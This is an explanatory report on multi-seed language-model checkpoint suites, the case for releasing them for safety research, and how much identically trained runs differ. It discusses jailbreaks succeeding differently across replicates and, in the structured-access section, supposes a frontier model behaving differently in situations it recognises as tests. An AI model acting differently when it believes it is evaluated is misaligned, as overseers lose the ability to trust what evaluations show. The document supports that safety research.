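# The case for releasing multi-seed checkpoint suites to support safety research

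## Multi-seed checkpoint suites and the releases that exist

A multi-seed checkpoint suite is a set of language models that a developer trains from the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and releases with copies of each model saved throughout training. Researchers use these suites to separate the effects of the recipe from the effects of chance in a particular run, which they can't do with a single model.

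Most publicly downloadable language models come from a single training run, so much of the research on their safety also concerns a single run. A team attacks a released model with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it has learned to refuse, or looks inside the model for the mechanism behind a refusal. The team then presents its results as findings about models of that kind. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) object that such work attributes the jailbreaks that succeed against one model to its training data and safety training, and overlooks the randomness of the run. Telling these causes apart requires a second model trained with the same recipe, and researchers who cannot afford to train one depend on someone else having released it.

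### Training runs, seeds and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights are also called parameters, and developers describe a model's size by how many it has, so a "410M" model has 410 million weights and a "1B" model has a billion.

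A training run begins from random weights, the initialization, which predict nothing useful. The training program takes a batch of text, measures how poorly the network predicts it (this quantity is the loss) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it takes the next batch. In the simplest version, one step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L(w_t; B_t)$$

where w_t stands for all the weights at step t, B_t for the batch, L for the loss, and η_t for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The optimizers in current use add refinements, such as a running memory of earlier moves, that make no difference to the point here.

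This equation has two sources of randomness. The program draws the starting weights w_0 at random, and it randomly shuffles the training text, which determines the batches B_0, B_1 and so on. It derives these random choices from a number called the seed. The recipe is everything else: the data, the architecture, the learning rates and the number of steps.

Two runs with different seeds thus start from different weights and take different first steps. They do not later arrive at the same weights, because each step depends on the current weights and because no single set of weights is best. For example, swapping two internal units of a trained network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves the output exactly the same. So different weights do not by themselves show that two models behave differently. Finding that out requires comparing what the models do or how they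 do it.

Even the same seed will not reproduce a run. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many terms in parallel, in an order that can vary between machines or executions, and the resulting discrepancies pass through the equation above tens of thousands of times.

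Chang and colleagues took a public 1B model and trained it twice more from its original seed, with the original code, the original data and bit-identical starting weights. After safety training, the reruns and the original were barely more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models trained from different seeds are. So if a developer keeps the seed but deletes the weights, nobody can recover the run, even with a complete published recipe.

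A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, saved the models in its Pythia suite before the first step, then after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth step up to 143,000. That makes 154 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely near the beginning. A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from the model that a shorter run would have produced, because training schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and the weights settle as it falls. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) studies how disagreement between replicates changes with the amount of training text. The paper could not measure this reliably on the public suites for this reason, so it used a new family of small models, each trained with a complete learning-rate schedule.

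### Seed, point in training, recipe

A release can vary the seed, the point in training or the recipe. Comparing seeds at the same step of the same recipe shows how much a result varies by chance. Comparing checkpoints from one run shows when and in what order abilities and internal structures appear. Comparing recipes shows what difference the data or the model's size makes.

Comparisons between recipes depend on seeds more than they may seem to. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1B models on 25 different bodies of text and found that the accuracy of runs on the same text could have a standard deviation as high as two percentage points. Anyone who trains one model on each of two texts and finds a gap of one point has learned very little about the texts. (DataDecide calls each body of text a "data recipe". Here "recipe" includes the model's size and settings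 as well, and DataDecide's 25 are "corpora".)

Suites also differ in what a new seed changes. In most, it changes both the initialization and the data order, so either could cause a difference between two runs. A new data order can also change the training sequences themselves. The software behind Pythia shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) points out that each seed therefore produces sequences that occur in no other run, with different documents packed together and different boundaries between sequences. A study that tracks a particular sequence across seeds has to account for this.

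A developer can also produce models that resemble replicates with less compute by training one model part of the way, copying it, and continuing each copy on a different order of the remaining text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much variety this yields and found that the later the copies branch, the less they differ, with the decline following a power law. Copies that branch late therefore understate how much independent runs would differ. The same caution applies to models that share all of their pretraining and differ only in the seed of their post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For the questions that follow, a replicate is a complete run from a fresh seed.

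### The small suites

Van der Wal and colleagues describe the two oldest suites, which date from 2021 and 2022. Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) trained ten models of the GPT-2 type, five at each of two sizes, 124M and 355M. It saved about 600 checkpoints per run, more than any later suite in this inventory. The MultiBERTs, which Sellam and colleagues published in 2022, are 25 runs of a single model, BERT-base. No other suite has as many replicates of one recipe, but only five of the runs have intermediate checkpoints, 28 each. BERT is also an encoder, which fills in gaps in a text, whereas current chatbots descend from GPT-2, which predicts the next word. The MultiBERTs are therefore of limited use for studying training dynamics in modern types of model.

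Pythia (Biderman et al., 2023) has ten model sizes, from 14M to 12B parameters. Each model trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same number of steps. This uniformity and the 154 checkpoints per model made Pythia a standard subject for research on learning and memorization. The original suite has only one run per size. EleutherAI also trained a second version, but it cannot serve as a replicate because it used a copy of the Pile without duplicate documents.

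PolyPythias adds nine runs to Pythia at each of five smaller sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), making ten per size with the originals. All 45 new runs follow Pythia's checkpoint schedule, which gives 6,930 new checkpoints. The suite stops at 410M because the developers used their computing budget for more seeds and checkpoints instead of larger models. They also released the shuffled text for every seed so that researchers can look up what a given run processed at a given step, although *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the records for seed 2 are missing.

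The download page for EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* suite lists six further 160M models meant to separate the two effects of a seed. According to the page, three vary only the data order and three vary only the initialization. The first three are a rare resource. The other three are in doubt because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they do not vary the initialization, and trained new models instead.

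DataDecide is the largest suite by number of runs. The Allen Institute for AI built it to test whether small experiments can predict which training text will produce the best larger model. It has a model for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4M to 1B parameters, and three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. Magnusson and colleagues also released the corpora, which allowed Chang and colleagues to repeat one of the runs from its original seed.

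However, the developers completed all three runs only at 1B. At the other thirteen sizes they stopped the second and third runs after 25% of the planned compute, because they wanted to predict the 1B results with little compute and repeating the small models in full would have defeated that aim. Under that plan, 400 of the 1,050 runs are complete, with 75 at 1B and one for each corpus at each smaller size. The other 650 replicate only the early part of a run, so researchers can use them to check whether three runs begin alike. For comparisons below 1B, researchers have to match the step as well as the seed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this, and several of the steps they used fall before the scheduled end.

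Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, released Parc ("parallel architecture"), a smaller suite and the only one of these that varies model architecture. It includes Pythia's transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and two architectures that process text through a running internal state, Mamba and RWKV. They trained each architecture with the same six seeds, and for a given seed all three received the same text at the same step. Differences between models that share a seed therefore cannot come from the data order. Parc has 73 checkpoints per run and 1,314 in all. Its runs are short, at 4,000 steps or about two billion tokens, which is less than one percent of what a Pythia model processed.

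### Larger models

Above 1B parameters, open releases usually document a single training run in detail. The Allen Institute's OLMo models are the best-known example. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses OLMo 2 7B checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 928,646, along with all seven released checkpoints of the instruction-following version. For OLMo 3, it uses 21 checkpoints from the first training stage, which ran to 1,413,814 steps, and more from two later stages. Researchers can use such a record to date the appearance of an ability to within a small part of the run, but however many checkpoints it contains, it can't show whether the ability would appear at the same point with another seed.

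A few large models have closely related counterparts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues collected 72 groups of comparable public models and sorted them by how closely the members are related. The first OLMo-7B has a separately trained "Twin" that can be compared with it after two trillion tokens. The Hubble models, at sizes up to about 8B, include sets whose training text differs by only 0.02 to 0.08% of tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put both in a category for reruns and small recipe changes, separate from the groups in which only the seed differs. Their list also contains a pair of 6.9B Pythia models whose names suggest a difference of seed, but one of the two has no documentation, and the pair was left out of the main analysis. The largest models on the list are two DeepSeek models with 671B parameters each, but these share their early training and are successive versions of a product.

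The largest suite with real replicates is now Delphi, which the open research project Marin published in May 2026. Marin built it to test whether a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the computation used to train it, could be fitted to small models and still predict the loss of much larger ones. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 runs, most of them small. The seven large ones are three seeds at 10^21 arithmetic operations, three at 10^22 and a single run at 10^23. Marin has also documented additional seeds, and with these Ravanbakhsh and colleagues find three replicates at each of eleven sizes, from 447M to 9.7B parameters. Delphi's largest replicated models are thus more than seven times the size of DataDecide's largest models and more than twenty times the size of PolyPythias's. Delphi's largest model overall, the 25B-parameter model from the 10^23 run, has no replicate.

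Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation page for one of the smaller runs, describes what comes with the weights. The training text is a mixture of three public collections of web pages, code and mathematics, and Marin supplies programs that rebuild the mixture exactly. Checkpoints from during training are also available, though the page doesn't give the number per run. The page also shows why parameter count is a poor guide to what a Delphi model is. This model has 6.7B parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. It belongs to a grid in which Marin gave models of different sizes the same amount of computation, so larger models received less text. The 9.7B replicates trained on about 160 billion tokens, which is reasonable for their size but only about half of what every Pythia model received, including the smallest.

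Before Delphi, the largest set of replicates in the research literature came from Madaan and colleagues, who in 2024 trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture, each from a different seed, on 210 billion tokens and analysed 21 checkpoints from each. Van der Wal and colleagues note that these remain unavailable. Checkpoints from smaller models are sometimes withheld too. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of brain activity, using five seeds. It released the code, the training text, the results and the models from seed 42, but not the checkpoints from seeds 43 to 46. Readers can recompute every statistic in the paper but can't run new analyses on the other four seeds. Retraining would produce four different models, because runs do not reproduce exactly.

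Another gap for safety research is that all the suites above, from the MultiBERTs to Delphi, consist of base models, meaning models before post-training. (OLMo's instruction-following checkpoints belong to single runs.) According to Marin, its models have had no instruction tuning or safety training, so anyone who wants to compare how replicates refuse must first train them to refuse. Chang and colleagues did this for all 75 of DataDecide's 1B runs. They gave each run the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds, and released the resulting 150 models along with smaller ones at 150M and 300M. These are the only safety-trained replicates in this inventory. They let researchers separate the effects of randomness in pretraining and post-training, but at sizes far below those of the models people use.

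The table sets out the main suites by date. "Runs per recipe" counts complete runs unless it says otherwise.

| Suite | Year | Model sizes | Runs per recipe | Checkpoints per run | Training text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral GPT-2 | 2021 | 124M, 355M | 5 | about 600 | OpenWebText, public | Larger sizes |
| MultiBERTs | 2022 | BERT-base only | 25 | 28, for 5 runs only | Wikipedia and books, as for BERT | Training record of 20 runs; models that continue text |
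| Pythia | 2023 | 10 sizes, 14M to 12B | 1 | 154 | The Pile, public | Replicates |
| Madaan and colleagues | 2024 | 7B | 10 | 21 | 210 billion tokens | Public access to the weights |
| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | 2024–2025 | 7B and others | 1 | Many, over several stages | Public | Replicates |
| PolyPythias | 2025 | 5 sizes, 14M to 410M | 10, with Pythia's own | 154 | The Pile, with a shuffled copy for each seed | Anything above 410M |
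| DataDecide | 2025 | 14 sizes, 4M to 1B, on 25 corpora | 3 at 1B; below that 1, plus 2 stopped at 25% | about 30 on average | All 25 corpora, public | Complete replicates below 1B |
| Parc | 2025 | 130M to 169M, in 3 architectures | 6 | 73 | OpenWebText, public | Anything after step 4,000 |
| Delphi | 2026 | 11 sizes with replicates, 447M to 9.7B; one model at 25B | 3; 1 at 25B | Saved during training, no stated number | Public mixture, with programs to rebuild it | A replicate at 25B; post-training |

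## The main views on releasing them

The largest public replicates have 9.7B parameters, and the largest safety-trained ones have 1B. Few people have argued at length about whether developers and funders should go beyond these sizes and make such releases routine. Most people with a view give it in a paragraph of a paper on another subject, or show it by how they spend their computing budget. The four views below do not divide researchers into rival camps. For example, Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and Oskar van der Wal worked on both Pythia, which has one run per size, and PolyPythias, which has ten.

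### Replicates as standard practice

The oldest argument for replicates distinguishes a model from the procedure that produced it. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which introduced a suite of 25 BERT models, Sellam and colleagues call the model an "artifact". Researchers who all download the same BERT weights learn about those weights. To find out whether BERT succeeds because of its design or because of the peculiarities of one artifact, they need more artifacts from the same procedure. Sellam and colleagues add that a public set of replicates, like a single public model, lets teams run experiments with little compute and compare results, because they all work on the same weights.

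Van der Wal and colleagues apply the argument to models that continue text. They write that slight changes in initialization or data order can produce large differences in final performance, so conclusions from single runs "may be misleading or incomplete". Their own runs were largely stable, but they needed replicates to find that out. Chang and colleagues conclude that red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave, may need to be repeated for each new run of the same recipe, and that the results are better interpreted across all available runs.

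Trott (2025) gives the fullest version of this argument in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the parts of a network that produce its behaviour. Trott borrows a distinction from psychology between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. Most interpretability researchers want general laws. When they study GPT-2, for example, they hope to learn that language models in general contain a certain circuit (a group of components that together perform some task). They are inferring from a sample to a population, like a psychologist who tests volunteers to learn about people, but their sample is often a single model.

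Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. By this definition, replicates are about as close to the original model as another model can be, so if interpretability findings generalize at all, they should generalize to replicates. Trott also distinguishes five ways in which two models could have "the same" circuit. The circuit's components might perform the same function in both models, appear at the same point in training, sit in the same position, relate to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. A finding can hold in some of these respects but not others. Testing whether a circuit appears at the same point in training requires both checkpoints and multiple seeds, which is the argument for releasing them together.

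Trott answers the objection that generalizability is too difficult to investigate because seeds and checkpoints are unavailable for most models. Trott concedes that the problem is even worse, since developers build models for commercial or particular research purposes, and so even all existing models together are not a representative sample of possible ones. But Trott argues that generalizability is still important to study, even if it is hard. Researchers can start with Pythia and OLMo 2, and they don't need checkpoints from during training to study where a component is located. Closing the gap will probably take large-scale coordination between institutions in several sectors. Trott asks only for more open models trained under controlled conditions and proposes no rule for developers.

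This argument for replicates applies to claims about recipes, training methods or language models in general. It applies much less to a company testing the one model it is about to deploy, because the company would learn little from replicates that it couldn't learn by testing the model directly.

### One run, documented in full

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) sets out the requirements for a model suite for scientific research. The models and their training data must be public, and the design must stay consistent across sizes that span several orders of magnitude. All the models must process the same text in the same order, and researchers must be able to match each checkpoint to the exact text the model had processed by then. The requirements do not include replicates. The Pythia team wanted to control as many sources of variation as possible, and a shared data order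 means that a difference between the 70M and the 12B model cannot come from the order of the text. However, this design does not measure how much data order matters.

Many questions about training can be answered with only one run. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from across the training of OLMo-1B, meaning they trained each one further on a specific task. They found that pretraining can improve a model in ways that show only after fine-tuning, and one run is enough to show that this can happen. Sun and Dredze encourage developers to release intermediate checkpoints and regret that very few large models come with them.

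A single run can even give some information about seeds. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, started from the observation that a model's benchmark scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Over the last 30 checkpoints of 1B training, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. They define a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of the scores at the last n checkpoints, divided by their mean:

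$$\text{noise} = \frac{s}{\bar m}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{(m_1-\bar m)^2 + \dots + (m_n-\bar m)^2}{n-1}$$

Here m_1 to m_n are the scores at these checkpoints, m̄ is their mean and s is their standard deviation. To test whether this quantity tracks variation between seeds, they trained ten 1B models that differed only in initialization and ten that differed only in data order. The variation between runs correlated closely with the variation between late checkpoints, with an R² of 0.82 for initialization and 0.86 for data order (an R² of 1 would be a perfect linear fit). A developer can therefore identify unreliable benchmarks at "no additional training cost". However, the two kinds of noise can correlate closely and still differ in size, and the method applies only to benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether another run would contain the same circuit or be vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

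Developers who hold this view would rather spend the saved compute on a larger model. LLM360, a project that publishes the full record of its training runs, did so with K2, a 65B model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *LLM360 K2*). It released 140 intermediate checkpoints and the exact sequence of training text. Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so this one run took about as much compute as 740 runs of Pythia's 410M model. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier fully reproducible models, at 12B parameters or less, lagged far behind the models in general use, which left outsiders unable to study problems that come with scale. One such problem is the loss spike, a sudden jump in training loss. K2 had two significant spikes, and after each the team continued training for a few steps and published the resulting checkpoints before restarting from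 an earlier point. Liu and colleagues also expect open models of this size to help researchers study the safety problems of large models.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has another reason to favour size and quality. Its OLMo 3 team argues in Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post about the launch, that fully open models must compete on performance to remain viable and cannot just replicate models released six to twelve months earlier. After the launch, Ai2 resumed reinforcement learning on its 32B reasoning model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to its *Olmo 3* (2025). This improved the model, but the same compute could have been used to train replicates of a small one.

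The money could also be spent on training models on a variety of data, as DataDecide did with 25 corpora. Ai2's newest suite, Olmicro, has five base models from 275M to 2.7B parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) uses Pythia as its example of a model suite and describes suites much as the Pythia team did, as families trained with a consistent recipe across several sizes.

### Training models to order

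Hardly anyone defends the third view as a policy, but many researchers act on it whenever the available suites don't fit their question. The best argument for it is that the builders of a suite have to guess what others will ask. To find out what causes an effect, a researcher needs models that differ in one chosen respect, and a general-purpose suite may not contain them. Heineman and colleagues trained their 20 models to separate the effects of initialization and data order. In DataDecide, one seed sets both, so Chang and colleagues trained two more 1B models, each with the starting weights of one released run and the data order of another.

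Researchers who train models for a specific experiment can sometimes start from a saved checkpoint instead of from the beginning. To test whether the pronouns in training text affect a model's gender bias, Biderman and colleagues went back to late checkpoints and repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training, about 21 and 63 billion tokens, after making most pronouns in the text feminine. This reduced bias on their target benchmark, and they recommend partial retraining as a key tool for studying the influence of data. The method requires a saved checkpoint and the exact text that followed it, so researchers who use it still depend on someone releasing both.

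The main objection to each team training its own models is cost. Van der Wal and colleagues built PolyPythias for researchers who cannot train even a 410M model. *Crystal* (2024), an earlier LLM360 paper, argues more generally that without released checkpoints, only "those with the financial resources to pretrain models" could do detailed research on training dynamics. Training separately also duplicates work. If ten teams each need three ordinary replicates of the same recipe, they will train thirty models in total, while a shared suite would need three.

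### Frontier checkpoints for approved researchers

Some safety researchers care most about frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, because their failures could do the most harm. In *AI labs can boost external safety research*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) lists ways the companies that build these models could help outside researchers. They could offer access before release, permission to fine-tune, access without content filters, access to activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to an answer), and "helpful-only" models, which are trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Stein-Perlman thinks all past public releases of weights were fine but expects such releases to become dangerous as models grow more powerful. Structured access avoids this danger because the company keeps the weights and lets approved researchers work with the model under its conditions.

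Stein-Perlman's reasoning also applies to checkpoints saved during training, though Stein-Perlman does not mention them. Suppose a researcher wants to know when in training a frontier model began to behave differently in situations it recognized as tests. If a 410M model never does this, its seeds and checkpoints will not help answer the question, however many are released.

Structured access can also limit what outside researchers look for, as an evaluator at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, describes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to the leading companies and had to show in advance how each one bore on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It therefore could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, or look for problems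 that nobody had thought of. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Researchers who download a public suite can look for any problem in it without asking a company's permission.

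The evaluator would prefer the arrangement in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a treaty between the United States and China. It would let anyone, not just approved outsiders, run any experiment that a company's own researchers can run, including fine-tuning, but not even those researchers could access the weights directly. The evaluator calls this "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system of outside audits.

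### Why developers decline

Developers seldom give reasons for withholding checkpoints. In *Intermediate Pretraining Checkpoints?*, a thread on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the user RylanSchaeffer asked for the checkpoints from one model's pretraining. The entire reply was "We don't have plans for this release."

Liu and colleagues say that large training runs are generally kept secret for business reasons, because the runs are expensive and companies want to protect what they learned from them. Storage also limits what willing developers can release. Each K2 checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes, and the team had uploaded 120 of the 360 it saved in the main stage of training. The other 240 would take up at least 24 terabytes.

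A company may also fear that its checkpoints would help others build more capable models. A participant in an alignment forum discussion has argued that publishing the products of training, perhaps including checkpoints, helps safety research more than capability research, because capability researchers mainly want to know how to train better models, whereas safety researchers mainly want to verify the properties of existing ones. The argument is stronger for finished weights than for checkpoints, because a sequence of checkpoints also records how the training went, and a competitor could learn from it.

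### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much runs of the same recipe differ. If they agree on everything that matters for safety, one well-documented run is enough and further seeds waste compute. But runs may be similar in some properties and different in others. For example, two runs could have equal benchmark scores and still be vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

People also disagree about whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Replicates and models trained to order are affordable mainly at small sizes, so both lose much of their value for safety if the findings do not carry over. Even K2, with 65B parameters, would then be an uncertain guide to larger models. That outcome would most help the case of those who want access to frontier checkpoints.

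The dispute over cost is about how else the compute could be used and how many seeds a useful suite needs. Whether a suite is worth its cost also depends on demand, since it saves money only if enough teams would otherwise have trained their own models.

The holders of all four views could agree about the risk of releasing a 410M base model and still disagree about a frontier one. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and can therefore decide who may study the model and what they may ask.

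## How much capabilities and training dynamics differ between seeds

The case for releasing one well-documented run assumes that a second run of the same recipe would turn out much the same. PolyPythias allows the most direct test of this because it has ten runs at each of five model sizes, all saved at the same training steps. Van der Wal and colleagues concluded that pretraining is largely stable. This is true of average scores and the order in which models learn, but not of individual answers, and two of the fifty runs went wrong.

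### Average scores

At each size, the ten runs had similar accuracy on the eight benchmarks that van der Wal and colleagues used, apart from the two failed runs at 410M. But four of the benchmarks are poor evidence of stability because models of every size scored at chance on them, and runs that are all guessing will have similar averages whatever they have learned. The evidence for stability comes from the other four, which test school science (ARC Easy and SciQ), physical common sense (PIQA) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA).

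Averages can be stable in larger models too. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained three 3B models on 21 billion tokens each, changing both the initialization and the data order. Averaged over ten benchmarks and six checkpoints, the models scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The spread is this small partly because the averaging cancels many differences. The first run scored highest of the three on RACE, a reading test, and lowest on OpenBookQA, a science test where scores ranged from 32.0 to 34.0.

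Scores on a single benchmark are less reliable. Magnusson and colleagues found a standard deviation of two percentage points for some corpora at 1B, so two runs could easily differ by three points. Allen-Zhu (2025, *Physics of Language Models*) reports swings of two to four points among 1.3B models trained on 100 billion tokens. Gains of about two points at this scale are often due to chance, and Allen-Zhu concludes that many comparisons between architectures are statistically unreliable.

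One run per recipe can still be enough when the effect is large. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares ways of cleaning web text, trained five 400M models on each of two corpora. The average score was 0.154 for one corpus and 0.142 for the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.004 within each. The worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other, so comparing any one run from each would have ranked the corpora correctly.

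Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that their main result varied between seeds on some measures. They tested pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before it trains on ordinary text. This raised the benchmark average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three seeds. But on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, it changed the score by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points. On BLiMP's quantifier section, the effect ranged from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 3.9, so a team that trained only one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain.

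*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the same method on several languages, partly with 154M models, and found it much less dependable. Three runs of an identical setup often differed so much that a gain in one could be absent from another, although one setup consistently improved results. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that their own results were steadier because they used large batches, which make each training step less random. If so, the variation between seeds in one training setup does not reliably predict the variation in another.

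### Individual answers

Two runs can have the same accuracy and get different questions right. To see how often this happens, van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0 at the same checkpoint. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each picked each option as often as it does now, but independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when the models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

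Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training at step 143,000. If each question has four options and the models pick each option equally often, p_e is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to only 62.5% of the questions, even though their average scores are nearly the same.

Some of this disagreement might just reflect answers that change between checkpoints of the same run, so Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each run's earlier checkpoints with its last one. Agreement within a run kept rising after step 10,000 while agreement between seeds did not, which means each run was settling on its own answers.

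The early peak is probably not a sign that the models had learned the same things. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that they all began with the same wrong answers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, give a fuller picture of this period by comparing the probabilities that replicates assign to every possible next token. They measured the difference between two models, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

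$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens s and is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in text the models had not trained on. They used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each size and found four phases.

Until about step 16, all models treat every token as almost equally likely, and little changes. Between steps 16 and 256 they quickly become more alike, because they all learn how common each token is and predict common tokens regardless of context. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they become less alike as each begins to use the context in a different way. After that they slowly become more alike again. Their loss falls throughout, so the models get better at predicting text even while they become less alike.

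Replicates of the larger models in the suite reconverge faster, while replicates of the smallest finish about as far apart as they started. By the end of training, replicates agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on function words, and they differ more on rare tokens than they did before training, and much of what distinguishes one text from another is in these words.

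Greater size reduces the disagreement, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the predictions of replicates and measured how far each model lay from the combined prediction. This distance shrinks roughly as

$$\text{disagreement} \propto N^{-\gamma}$$

where N is the number of parameters and γ lies between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the family of models. Delphi has the highest value, 0.20. Even there, going from 447M parameters to 9.7B, a 22-fold increase, removes a little less than half of the disagreement. The rest of the models' avoidable error shrinks faster, so differences between runs make up a growing share of what larger models get wrong.

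### The order of learning

The course of training varies much less than individual answers do. Michaelov and colleagues compared language models' predictions with n-gram probabilities. A word's n-gram probability is how likely it is, based on the training text, to follow the n − 1 words before it. At first, a model's predictions follow the frequency of single words. They then come to resemble two-word statistics, then three-word statistics, and so on up to five words, the longest sequences studied. This happened in every model, from 14M to 12B parameters and in all three architectures, though the timing differed between models.

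These curves varied so little between seeds that the confidence intervals are almost invisible in the plots. The largest exception came from a single checkpoint of one GPT-2 run. In the Parc suite, the word probabilities from any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93 at every step from 80 onward, even between different architectures.

A correlation of 0.93 is compatible with the disagreement over individual answers, because it leaves about 14% of the variance unshared and a multiple-choice answer can flip on a small difference in probability. Correlation also misses some differences entirely. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that rely only on word frequency would correlate almost perfectly even if one were much more confident than the other.

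Van der Wal and colleagues found a similar regularity inside the models. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict linguistic information such as parts of speech from a model's internal activations. The probes began to succeed around step 1,000, and their accuracy had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The accuracy curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. However, any two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly, so this figure mainly confirms that the curves have that general shape in common.

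Averages can also hide a minority of cases in which the seed matters a lot. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tracked how three seeds learned a set of grammatical patterns under 3,264 combinations of pattern and training setup. It converted accuracy to a learning score between 0 and 1 and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the seeds. The median gap was 0.020, but the mean was three times as large, and in a tenth of the combinations the gap was 0.160 or more. The conversion is designed to shrink differences near chance, so the small median partly reflects patterns that no seed had learned.

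It is still unclear whether initialization or data order causes more of the variation. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* tracked how much different kinds of text contribute to learning at each stage. The stages were the same across seeds, except in one of the failed 410M runs, and data order seemed to matter somewhat more than initialization. But that comparison used the three 160M models whose initialization does not in fact vary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that they also share the original model's data order. The comparison was therefore between imperfect reruns and models with a new data order, and it does not measure the effect of initialization.

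### Training maps and the two failed runs

To find runs that had gone wrong, van der Wal and colleagues first looked at final accuracy on the four informative benchmarks. They called a run an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for its model size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes.

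Van der Wal and colleagues then looked for the same failures in the weights, using what they call training maps. For every checkpoint, they calculated 14 statistics, such as the average size and the variance of the weights, and standardized them across seeds. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences of statistics. In such a model, a process moves between a small number of unobserved states, each of which tends to produce certain measurements. Fitting the model means estimating what each state looks like and how likely each move between states is. They allowed five states and assigned every checkpoint to one of them. A run's training map is the sequence of states it passes through.

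Nearly all runs passed through the five states in the same order, without going back. At 160M parameters, they also made each transition at nearly the same time, with standard deviations of at most 1,600 steps. The two failed runs entered the third state too early, never made the normal transition to the fourth, and later returned to states they had already left. These deviations began well before the runs' benchmark scores fell.

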